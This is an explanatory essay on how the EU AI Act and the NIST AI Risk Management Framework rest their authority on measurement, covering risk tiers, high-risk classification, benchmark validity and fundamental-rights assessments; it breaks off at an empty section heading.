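# Writing AI ethics into law and standards: how the EU AI Act and the NIST framework rest their authority on measurement

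## From ethics principles to rules, and why numbers carry authority

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, and the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary guidance, both try to turn general principles of AI ethics into instructions that organisations can follow. They translate moral concerns such as fairness, privacy and respect for rights into tasks that engineers and compliance staff already know how to do: identifying and rating risks, running tests and keeping records. Both owe some of their authority to this translation, because a rule based on tests and fixed steps seems to require less trust than one based on an official's opinion of what is fair. Quantified legitimacy, as the term is used here, is the claim that a rule deserves acceptance because its judgments rest on measurement and fixed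 procedure rather than anyone's discretion.

### The principles and the two rulebooks

Ethics guidelines for AI multiplied after 2016. Companies, governments, professional societies and campaign groups published their own, and by 2019 there were dozens. Most included fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability, but they gave developers little help when two principles conflicted, and nobody could enforce them.

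The EU's turn to ethics began earlier. Frahm and Schiølin (2023), in *Toward an ‘Ever Closer Union’*, trace it to 1991, when the EU set up a group of advisers on the ethics of biotechnology, a subject that badly divided its member states. They argue that the EU has since used ethics to justify its authority over new technologies, and that ethics works differently from its older method of harmonising markets through technical standards. Technical standards get their credibility from supposedly neutral scientific expertise, whereas ethical guidelines appeal openly to European values.

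In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 people from industry, universities and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, set out seven requirements. AI systems should be under human oversight, robust and safe, careful with personal data, transparent, fair to different groups of people, and good for society and the environment, and someone should be accountable for them. The requirements were not binding, but the group attached a list of questions for developers to work through, so the guidelines had already begun to turn principles into procedure. The preamble to the AI Act restates the seven requirements, and the Act makes several of them legal duties, including human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency. Legislators left environmental well-being mostly to voluntary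 codes.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it in 2024. It binds companies that develop AI systems for the EU market, wherever they are based, and organisations that use those systems in their work. Its duties are stricter for uses that the legislators judged riskier, and breaches can bring large fines. In 2026 another law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and postponed its requirements for high-risk systems. In form, the AI Act is a product-safety law. The provider of a high-risk system must check it against the requirements and put the CE mark on it, as makers of toys and lifts do. The openly European values of 2019 are thus now applied through the older system of standards and conformity checks, which Frahm and Schiølin treat as a different source of authority.

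NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce whose traditional work is measurement, published the AI RMF in January 2023 after Congress directed it to. The framework is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, and it groups risk management under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. No organisation has to adopt it, and NIST cannot punish those that ignore it.

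Political scientists distinguish three sources of legitimacy, the quality that would lead people to accept the EU AI Act or the NIST framework as rightful. Input legitimacy comes from who takes part, for instance through elections or consultation. Output legitimacy comes from how good the results are. Fritz Scharpf made these two familiar in the study of the EU, and Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from whether the people running the process are open, consistent and answerable for what they do. Measurement contributes most to throughput and output legitimacy, because a fixed test treats every applicant alike and a good score suggests a good result. But a test doesn't give anyone a vote, and the people whom an AI system sorts or scores may have had no part in choosing the test.

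### Why distrust produces numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter offered an alternative to two obvious explanations for the spread of numbers in public life: that they are more accurate than judgment, or that officials would like to resemble physicists. His *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) summarizes the argument.

Porter argues, roughly, that people in a close-knit group can settle questions by judgment, much of it unspoken, because they know and trust one another. Outsiders cannot follow that judgment and, if they have reason to be suspicious, cannot tell expertise from favouritism. Officials or experts with secure standing can ignore such doubts, but those with weak standing cannot, so they give up some of their discretion and bind themselves to a rule that anyone could apply with the same result. The rule reassures outsiders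 because the person applying it appears to have no say in the outcome. Porter calls this mechanical objectivity and, in a summary of the book on his university's website, describes it as "the use of rules to confine and tame the personal and subjective".

On this account, a profession that calculates everything is showing weakness. Porter defines an elite as the people entitled to exercise discretion over matters of public interest, and the calculating professions mostly do not qualify. Economists may be close to power, but Porter calls theirs "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". They have it only because others assume that they follow the method and add nothing of their own.

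His most everyday example is income tax. Although nobody has found a formula for each citizen's just contribution, tax codes are rigid because people asked simply to pay a fair share would plead hardship, and officials free to decide what each person owed would soon look arbitrary or corrupt.

Accountants came under the same pressure. In the 1920s and 1930s leading American accountants argued that figures alone often mislead, that accountancy is an art of interpretation, and that the public would do better to rely on professional judgment. They largely lost. Federal regulators feared for investors' confidence and wanted standard categories, and the profession set up its own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. British actuaries had been in a stronger position in the nineteenth century, as Porter's book recounts. When a parliamentary committee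 wanted a procedure for telling sound life insurers from doomed ones, experienced actuaries replied that no formula could do it, and that uniform rules might yield "uniform errors". They had the standing to say so. (The actuaries' objection is a good one, and it applies to a great many AI tests.)

Porter's fullest case is cost-benefit analysis, the practice of adding up a project's gains and losses in money and comparing the totals. It was developed as an administrative routine by the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams, levees and waterways, rather than by academic economists. According to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of Porter's book, other officials in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority alone, so the Corps had little need of standard methods. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then required the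 benefits of every flood-control project to exceed its costs. The act also released a great deal of money, which drew opposition. Electricity companies objected to power from public dams, railroads objected to subsidised canals, and both sent representatives to congressional hearings to ask how the Corps had drawn its samples, forecast its freight and chosen its interest rates. They won few of these disputes, but they made it very hard for the Corps to keep defending its own discretion.

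Rival agencies did more damage. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build the same large dam. Under a presidential directive devised for the case, the choice of agency was to depend on the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control. Each agency counted benefits by a method that favoured itself. Congress backed the Corps and President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. Uniform methods came to seem the only way to prevent another such fight, and in Porter's account this is what drove the search for them. The Bureau of the Budget, and later the courts, pushed the agencies to adopt uniform methods, and the agencies hired economists to apply them.

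Drug regulation followed a similar course and is perhaps the nearest precedent for AI. American regulators wanted statistical tests of medicines because the field was so fiercely contested that a regulator's judgment was hard to distinguish from an arbitrary decision.

Porter thinks people still exercise judgment when they follow rules. Accountants quietly make many judgments in work that looks routine, and statisticians have disagreed for a century over which method is correct, while textbooks for psychologists and sociologists presented "the statistical method" as a single thing. Rules move judgment into the choice of categories, methods and thresholds, where outsiders seldom look.

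Porter's evidence is mostly American, and he holds that European elites long had enough credibility to manage without much show of objectivity. But the EU's own institutions resemble the exposed officials he describes, because they have to persuade 27 member states and a public that does not elect the Commission directly. NIST can't compel anyone, so it has to rely on its credibility. Distrust may therefore help explain why the AI Act and the AI RMF rely on measurement, but other explanations are possible. The Commission had decades of product-safety law to copy, and NIST, as a measurement institute, would probably have chosen measurement in any political climate. Porter's argument also leaves open whether the numbers that distrusted officials adopt are any good.

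### What a measure does to its object

To weigh a dam's irrigation benefits against its flood protection, someone first has to express both in dollars. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) names this step commensuration, defines it as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric", and analyses it as a form of power. Part of that power lies in deciding whether anyone may reject the metric and call something incommensurable. Once the directive had set the metric for the Kings River, people who cared about farms and people who cared about floods had to argue in terms of accounting. The concept of risk can also give different AI harms a common metric. A wrongly refused benefit payment, an injury and an invasion of privacy have little in common, but each can be entered in the same table with a likelihood and a severity.

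Auditing also changes the organisations being audited. *The Audit Society*, Michael Power's study of the growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, describes how the financial audit spread to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. Power, an accounting scholar, traces the growth to political demands for accountability, and his subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, reflects his view that much of the result is ritual. Auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls rather than the work it is supposed to control. The organisation learns to produce what auditors can examine, and everyone is reassured that an audit has happened. Such an audit can be entirely sincere and still give outsiders very little evidence of whether patients or pupils are better off.

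Whether the number is about the right thing in the first place is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is supposed to stand for. The idea comes from psychological testing. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought it into the debate on algorithmic fairness, and they begin with something easy, a person's height. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus an error:

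reading = true height + error

If the errors in measuring height are random and unbiased, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. Researchers cannot observe socioeconomic status directly, so they must infer it from something observable, such as income. An artist with a fortune and no salary will then be classified as poor. Measuring the artist's income again will not help, because the error comes from assuming that income represents status.

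Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people attribute to biased algorithms are mismatches of this kind. In their clearest example, American hospitals used models to choose patients for extra-support programmes. The programmes were for patients with the greatest care needs, but the models predicted care costs. Black patients had generated much lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had had less access to care. In one model that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to rate defendants, has a similar mismatch. It defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which misses crimes that lead to no arrest and counts arrests of innocent people.

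Validity has several aspects, and a measure can do well on one and badly on another. Scores should cover the whole concept (content validity). They should agree with other sound measures of the same concept (convergent validity) and should not accidentally track a different one (discriminant validity). Jacobs and Wallach also count the social consequences of using the scores as part of validity. They warn that agreement between measures can mislead. COMPAS would probably agree with any other tool that treats arrests as crimes, but this would show only that the two tools share an assumption. For Jacobs and Wallach, validity is a matter of degree, and someone has to argue for it.

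Fairness is harder still, because people understand it in several ways that can conflict. Jacobs and Wallach call it an essentially contested construct for this reason. Two engineers who share an idea of fairness may have a technical dispute over how best to calculate it, but if their ideas of fairness differ, the dispute is about values. Jacobs and Wallach want people to conduct it openly as a dispute about values. Putting it in mathematical terms makes it inaccessible to the people the system is most likely to affect.

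Researchers have since looked at how well AI tests meet this standard. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. About 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so about 59% of the benchmarks had a disputed definition or none. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from findings like these that many benchmarks are "largely useless". The review doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a benchmark may still be valid even if its makers never argued for its validity. But a regulator who relies on such a benchmark is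 taking its validity on trust, even though the number was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by running 53 models through 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in much the same order, but those for safety concepts often did not. When scored for accuracy, BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, so a developer could improve a model's "bias" score by making it better at reasoning. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that developers report when they release a commercial model. Desai and colleagues note that the weak agreement among safety tests may mean that some are invalid, or that their makers had different and equally defensible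 ideas of safety. The second possibility would also be a problem for a law, because the choice of benchmark would then determine what "safe" means.

### The case for numbers

Porter also sees a case for measurement. In 2017 he told Adam Florin of the magazine *Triple Canopy* that rule-bound rigour "enforces a kind of equality", since nobody gets special treatment. His example is a welfare office in which a few officials hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. Even without ill will, they may well favour people whose suffering is close to them, which is especially bad for anyone they see as different. Many decisions that organisations now hand to AI systems, including decisions about credit, jobs and benefits, used to depend on this sort of discretion, and the people who lost out rarely had a number they could dispute.

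Numbers can also restrain the powerful. Before 1936, the congressional committees that oversaw the Corps were made up of members who wanted projects for their own districts, and they did not check its calculations closely. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) quotes Porter's description of the 1936 act as an effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits". Patronage continued under the cost-benefit test, but patrons had to produce a calculation that their opponents could attack.

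That openness to attack may be the best thing about numbers. The railroads could question the Corps's freight forecasts because the Corps had made forecasts. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the health-care models because the models had an explicit target, cost, which the researchers could compare with patients' actual health. A doctor's unrecorded hunch about who deserves extra care might be just as biased, but nobody could have shown it. Critiques of benchmarks also depend on measurement. Desai and colleagues needed comparable scores from 53 models to discover that something was wrong with BBQ, and such comparisons are impossible when every developer describes its own system in its own words. Some researchers therefore want to improve measurement rather than reduce it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes applying the formal models of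 psychological testing to benchmark results as a way out of the present crisis in evaluation.

Di Fiore, Kuc-Czarnecka and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenge of Quantification*, a survey of the critics, likewise say they object to the abuse of numbers, not their use. But they note that outsiders may struggle to check the numbers, because "fighting a number with a number", as activists put it, takes data, skill and money that an ordinary citizen does not have. The railroads had these resources, but a rejected job applicant does not, and may not know that a score existed. Resta (2024), in *The Power of Numbers and the Role of Law*, adds that people seldom resist the power of numbers, because it looks voluntary and rational and nobody seems to be giving orders. Porter told Florin that a decent but imperfect indicator often performs terribly once people gain by conforming to it, and a legal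 requirement gives them a strong reason to conform.

So the case for numbers is strongest when the realistic alternative is unchecked discretion and outsiders can examine the figures. Porter would let professional judgment temper the rules somewhat, though a distrusted authority is in a weak position to ask for this.

### Four questions for each case

Four questions help judge whether a measure deserves its authority: what it measures and whether that stands for what matters, who chose it, what the result justifies, and what it leaves out. In the flood-control test of 1936, the Corps measured a project's benefits and costs in dollars. Congress had chosen the standard, while the Corps, at first, chose the methods. Construction could go ahead if the benefits exceeded the costs. Because the test compared totals, it left out who would enjoy the benefits and who would bear the costs, so a dam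 could pass even if it flooded one valley to enrich another.

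## The AI Act's risk tiers: who decided what counts as high risk

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk roughly as an engineer would, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Act has no formula for combining the two and no scale for comparing different harms, such as a lost job and a broken arm. Most companies won't need a formula or scale to find out which rules apply to them, because the Act sorts AI systems mostly by intended use. Officials and politicians drew up a list of uses, and providers check whether their system's use is on it.

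### The tiers and the ways into the high-risk one

Article 5 bans certain practices. The 2024 text had eight bans, which cover, for example, manipulation likely to cause significant harm, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, check data and accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and deepfakes carry transparency duties, so that people can tell when they are talking to a machine or looking at a fabricated image. Most other systems face hardly any specific duties. (General-purpose models have a separate tier.)

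The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system can become high-risk through product law or through its use. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, but only if EU law already requires an outside body to check that product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

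Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems from the high-risk category. A provider may treat a system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates things like their work performance or reliability, can never be exempt. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The exemption depends on the terms "significant" and "materially", which have no numerical thresholds.

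### One use, step by step

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications, scores each applicant against the vacancy and shows recruiters the top five. The software counts as AI under the Act if it infers from the applications how to produce its scores. Article 5 does not ban ranking CVs, but a feature that read applicants' emotions from video interviews would run into its ban on emotion recognition at work, which the Commission interprets as covering recruitment. Product law is irrelevant here, but point 4(a) of Annex III lists recruitment and selection among high-risk uses. The legislators gave their reason in *Recital 57*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces: such systems may appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers. This reason does not include an estimate of how often the software wrongly rejects someone.

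The exemption in Article 6(3) is the harder part. In draft examples for employment, the European Commission treats ranking software as high-risk even when recruiters can override it, because its scores are "a primary input for decision-making". Systems that only organise CVs in a searchable database are exempt, as are those that check with the bar association whether an applicant is really a lawyer. Software that runs background checks and labels applicants "high risk" is not exempt, because it profiles them. The draft describes the CV database as a narrow procedural task but cites the point of Article 6(3) about preparatory tasks, probably by mistake. The database example is also less clear-cut than it looks, because recruiters who search 2,000 CVs may read only the first page of results, in which case the sorting order has a good deal of influence on who gets an interview.

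A company classifies its own product, under the supervision of national authorities. The classification depends on the purpose the company states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose assistant marketed for every purpose would be high-risk unless the company consistently excluded high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the sales material promoted them. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

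A provider can place its product in a tier without measuring how well it works. A careful CV ranker and a badly biased one both count as high-risk, and the differences between them matter only when the provider has to meet the requirements. There is a decent case for classifying products by use. In 2021 the Commission considered letting providers assess their own risks under general criteria, and conceded that this might catch dangerous uses that a list would miss. It rejected the idea because companies would not have known in advance whether the law applied to them. A list is predictable and treats competitors alike, the virtues Porter finds in rigid tax codes. The list's authority then depends on how the uses on it were chosen.

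### How the Commission made its list

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposed Act, describes how officials decided which uses of AI were high risk. They began with 132 uses from a technical report by two international standards bodies, added others suggested by the European Parliament and others, and judged them all by ten criteria. The criteria include how widely organisations use a system, whether it has already caused harm or serious concern, how many people it could affect, whether they can opt out, how vulnerable they are, and whether anyone can reverse the result. The assessment calls the criteria "objective and non-discriminatory" because they treat similar systems similarly, wherever the systems come from. "Objective" here means that the procedure is consistent, which companies have good reason to want. But the assessment doesn't weight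 the criteria, so someone still has to judge whether a reversible harm to millions is more serious than an irreversible harm to a few.

The assessment speaks of uses with "demonstrated" high risks, but a page later it concedes that robust and representative evidence of harm from AI is "scarce", because nobody was collecting the data. The officials relied on the criteria and on other sources to fill the gap. They also applied the standard of proof unevenly. They left out tax administration, which Parliament had wanted on the list, partly because they saw insufficient evidence of harm there. (They also thought existing law covered it.)

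Article 7 sets rules for changing the list, based on similar criteria. The Commission may add a use if it falls within one of the eight areas and its risk is at least as great as that of uses already listed. It must consider eleven factors, including the system's autonomy, the data it processes, the imbalance of power between users and the people affected, and the system's likely benefits. It may remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that overall protection does not fall. The Commission therefore judges new uses against the existing list, so if the legislators set the threshold in an odd place, Article 7 keeps it there. Only legislators can add an area or a ban. EDRi (2021), a network of digital-rights groups, had asked for ways to update both.

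The numbers in the impact assessment are mostly about cost. It compared five options:

- a voluntary label for trustworthy AI;
- separate laws for particular sectors or uses;
- one law with requirements for high-risk systems only;
- the same law plus voluntary codes of conduct for other systems;
- one law with requirements for all AI.

The Commission chose the high-risk law with voluntary codes. Its officials estimated that data checks, documentation and information for users would cost a provider at most about €10,000 per system, or €6,000 to €7,000 after subtracting work that companies would do anyway. They assumed that an average system costs €170,000 to develop and put the burden at roughly 4–5% of that, although their own figures work out at 3.5–4.1%. They then applied the percentage to a high forecast of European AI investment in 2025:

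all AI: €65 billion × 4–5% ≈ €3 billion

high-risk AI only: €3 billion × 5–15% ≈ €100–500 million

The 5–15% was a guess. The officials reasoned that high-risk uses would be exceptional, and they acknowledged that they could not estimate costs precisely until the legislators had decided on the list. The consultants' report behind the cost figures, the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), used 10%. A critique published by Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, quotes the report's caveat that "the actual proportion is unknown". The compliance cost per system is the same in both calculations, so the whole gap between €3 billion and €500 million comes from the assumed share. A narrower law is bound to cost less, but nobody had measured by how much.

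Researchers at appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, later applied the draft law to 106 AI systems used in companies and reported the results in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). They classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not classify the remaining 40%, so the true high-risk share of their sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The sample was not random and the draft changed afterwards, so these figures do not refute the Commission's estimate. The unclear 40% is more troubling, because the main advantage of a classification rule is that different people can apply it and get the same result. Many of the unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety. The Commission's draft guidelines may settle some of them.

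### What the public had told the Commission

The Commission also presented its plan as supported by public consultation. Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2022), in *Of Hypothesis and Facts*, checked the proposal against two consultations held in 2020. In the larger one, 1,216 companies, organisations and individuals responded to the Commission's White Paper, an earlier policy document. About 38% agreed that new duties should focus on high-risk systems, and 27% disagreed. (The Commission's figures are 42.5% and 30.6%, apparently because it left out respondents who skipped the question.) Only 22% endorsed the White Paper's definition of high risk, and the written answers leaned towards separate rules for each sector. The Commission proposed a single law for all sectors anyway. Grozdanovski and De Cooman conclude that the consultations served an approach the Commission seemed to have chosen already.

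Some of this evidence is too weak to fully support the conclusion. On the definition of high risk, 63% of respondents gave no answer and under 5% disagreed, so support was low mostly because people did not answer. The Commission also changed that definition. The White Paper had required both a risky sector and a risky use, but the Commission's impact assessment dropped the sector test, since a tool that manages documents in a court is fairly harmless. Grozdanovski and De Cooman could not read the written answers attached to the White Paper consultation and relied on the Commission's summaries. More fundamentally, a consultation records the opinions of people who chose to respond, and even a large majority of them would not show how often AI harms anyone.

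But another of their objections is convincing. They found nothing in the consultations to support the proposal's assumption that the dangers of AI rise in four steps. The scarcity of data acknowledged in the impact assessment also supports this objection.

Views also differed between groups, which matters for input legitimacy and doesn't show in the averages. Among small and medium-sized companies, 51% wanted to limit new duties to high-risk systems and 21% did not. Among civil society organisations, more opposed this limit than supported it, and individual citizens made up almost half of all opponents. Broadly, the people who would have to comply preferred a narrow law, while many of those the systems would be used to judge wanted a wider one, and the Commission could not have chosen between them by calculating risk.

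### Risk or rights

The Commission could also have built the law around individual rights. If hiring software rejects a woman because of her sex, discrimination law gives her a claim whether such rejections are common or rare. Risk regulation instead addresses applicants as a group. It requires the provider to find out how the system might go wrong and reduce the risk to an acceptable level before selling the system.

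Margot Kaminski, an American legal scholar, argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that treating AI's harms as risks is a choice with consequences. She writes that regulators who take this approach usually try to fix a technology so that people can use it, and seldom consider whether people should use it at all. The approach works poorly for harms that are hard to quantify, can make policy decisions look technical, and rarely provides compensation for the injured. The European Commission's impact assessment fits her description closely. More than 60 campaign groups had asked for bans on AI in areas including predictive policing, the allocation of social security benefits, and border control. The Commission declined, reasoning that requirements for transparency, accuracy and human oversight would deal with the problems "without the need to prohibit outright". It also said that its rules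 would protect people "without creating new rights". Legislators later added a right, in Article 86, to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

Orwat and colleagues make a related argument in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that a risk assessment cannot settle what dignity, privacy or equality requires, because each has several reasonable interpretations and the assessor has to choose one first. The Act leaves many of these choices to companies and standards bodies, which have a weaker democratic mandate than a parliament.

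In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* (2023), Grozdanovski and De Cooman point out that older EU risk regulation, on health and the environment for example, dealt with physical dangers that scientists could measure. The AI Act keeps the vocabulary of risk but applies it largely to violations of rights, which are difficult to quantify. They argue that the Commission based its approach far more on the EU's values and existing laws than on facts about AI. De Gregorio and Dunn, in *The European Risk-Based Approaches* (2022), find that EU digital law more generally uses risk to balance constitutional interests. Under the EU's data protection law, companies do much of that balancing themselves, whereas the AI Act's legislators did most of it in advance. Their "high-risk" label often means roughly that they considered a use of AI important enough to regulate.

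The contrast between risk and rights has limits. Most fundamental rights permit proportionate restrictions, so a judge who applies them also weighs competing interests. Rejected applicants can still use discrimination and data protection law to challenge hiring software. The AI Act adds duties for providers that apply before anyone complains, which is valuable when victims may never learn that software rejected them. I think Kaminski's argument establishes a narrower point, that nobody can justify the choice of a risk-based law by measuring risks, because the decision to count harms that way comes first.

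### The political defence and the changes of 2026

If the tiers express values, their best defence may be that elected politicians chose them. The Parliament and the Council both changed the Commission's list. The Council of the European Union (2021) rewrote all of Article 6 in its compromise text and added digital infrastructure to Annex III. The Commission had proposed only a transparency duty for emotion recognition in most settings, but the final Act bans it at work and in schools and treats it as high-risk elsewhere. The legislators also added systems meant to influence voters to the list, although the Commission had left election campaigns to other laws. They banned one form of predictive policing, the prediction of a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality traits. These changes seem to have come much more from argument and bargaining than from new measurements.

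On this defence, legislators don't have to prove that hiring software injures more people than music recommendations do. They can argue in public that access to work matters more, and voters can hold them accountable for that judgement. The Commission itself wrote in 2000 that deciding what level of risk is acceptable is "an eminently political responsibility". Grozdanovski and De Cooman quote this and accept it, but they cite EU case law to argue that political aims do not release officials from the duty to gather and assess the best available evidence. Both positions seem right, because politicians can decide that fair access to work deserves protection, but whether a given kind of software threatens it is a factual question. If the list rests on votes, however, the Commission cannot also claim the authority of a neutral risk assessment for it, as it wanted to. The defence also justifies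 the bans and Annex III better than the exemption in Article 6(3), which lets a company make the first decision about its own product.

The legislators exercised the same political judgment in 2026. The amending law, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The ban on intimate images is based on consent, not on an estimate of how often such images cause harm. Testing becomes relevant again for general image generators. A company may not sell one if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material with it and it lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this, though the law sets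 no failure rate for "reliably".

Other amendments narrow the product route. AI that only improves convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A product no longer makes its AI high-risk if it needs an outside check only for reasons other than health or safety, such as radio interference. Orrick adds that machinery has moved to a part of Annex I where fewer of the Act's duties apply directly. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the Act, so that those laws can apply in place of the Act's own requirements. This will require officials to make their own comparison of levels of protection.

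The high-risk duties for Annex III uses such as hiring now start in December 2027. The legislators did not change Articles 6(3) or 7. Providers that use the exemption in Article 6(3) must still register their systems, although the Commission had proposed abolishing that duty.

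## Scoring risks to fundamental rights

Two articles of the AI Act require an assessment of what a high-risk system could do to people's rights. Article 9 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system, and Article 27 to some deployers, the organisations that use it. Neither article requires a numerical score. But the Act defines risk as probability combined with severity, and risk managers already use the risk matrix to combine the two. They rate each harm from 1 to 5 for probability and for severity, multiply the ratings, and deal with the highest results first.

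### When the provider may stop

Article 9, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires the provider to manage risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates them for both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It later adds any risks that appear in data from customers. It must first design out each risk as far as is technically feasible, then control what design can't remove, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A round of this work ends when the remaining risk, called the residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable" for each hazard and for the whole system.

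Article 9 does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. In practice the provider does, perhaps with a technical standard as a guide, and a national market surveillance authority can disagree later. Nor does the article set an acceptable level of risk. The provider must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance, but these need only suit the system's purpose. A maker of CV-ranking software might tolerate the wrongful rejection of 5% of qualified applicants, or of 1%, and the Act does not settle which is right. The amount of testing matters too, because a company that tests its software on 200 applications will probably miss problems that 20,000 would have revealed.

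Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. This spares providers from answering for things they can't control. Read literally, though, it excludes any harm that no redesign or instruction could reduce, and such a harm may be the best reason not to sell the system.

Before the Act was final, Fraser and Bello y Villarino called the Commission's original rule on acceptable risk unworkable in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023). They argued for amendments that would make reasonableness, costs and benefits part of judging acceptability, with more guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people concerned. The final Article 9 uses "reasonably" to limit which risks count, but it doesn't tell providers to weigh costs against benefits when they decide what is acceptable.

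*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects acceptable residual risk to the principle from safety regulation that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Broadly, a provider keeps reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. This would give providers a stopping point, but to apply it to discrimination, someone would have to decide how much a provider should spend to prevent one more discriminatory rejection.

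Alessandro Mantelero, a legal scholar at the Politecnico di Torino, argues in *The AI Act* (2025) that legislators leave so much open because they tolerate some harm from a young technology in return for later benefits. He points out that explosions were common in the early years of steam power, and that lawmakers introduced stricter liability only once safety measures had become easier and cheaper. This explanation is plausible, but the people who bear the harm may not be the ones who later benefit.

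### Acceptable and trustworthy

The EU calls AI that meets its requirements "trustworthy". Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, object that this treats trustworthiness and acceptable risk as the same thing. Göksal, Solarte Vasquez and Chochia (2024), in *The EU AI Act's Alignment within the European Union's Regulatory Framework*, draw on earlier research to distinguish trust in a system's reliability and competence from trust that it reflects benevolence and integrity. A low residual risk is some evidence of reliability, but a benefit claimant could believe that a welfare office's software rarely makes mistakes and still distrust the office because of how it treated her last time. And because the provider doesn't have to ask her, its finding that a risk is acceptable doesn't show that she has accepted it.

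### The deployer's assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must do one for the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. Recital 96 gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. Any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must also do an assessment. A public hospital that uses CV software to rank job applicants therefore has to assess the effect on their rights, while a clothing chain that uses the same software does not.

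According to Article 27, as the European Commission published it before the 2026 amendments, the assessment has six parts:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

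The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form, but needs no approval. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. None of the assessment's six parts requires the deployer to consult the people affected, to show that it needs the system, or to stop at a set level of risk.

During the negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, some companies wanted to abolish the assessment. *AI Omnibus*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-rights organisation, reports that it survived and that deployers may now refer to the data protection impact assessments that EU privacy law already requires of them. ECNL supports this change but warns that data protection assessments rarely cover other rights well and that deployers do not publish them.

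### One pair of harms, two rankings

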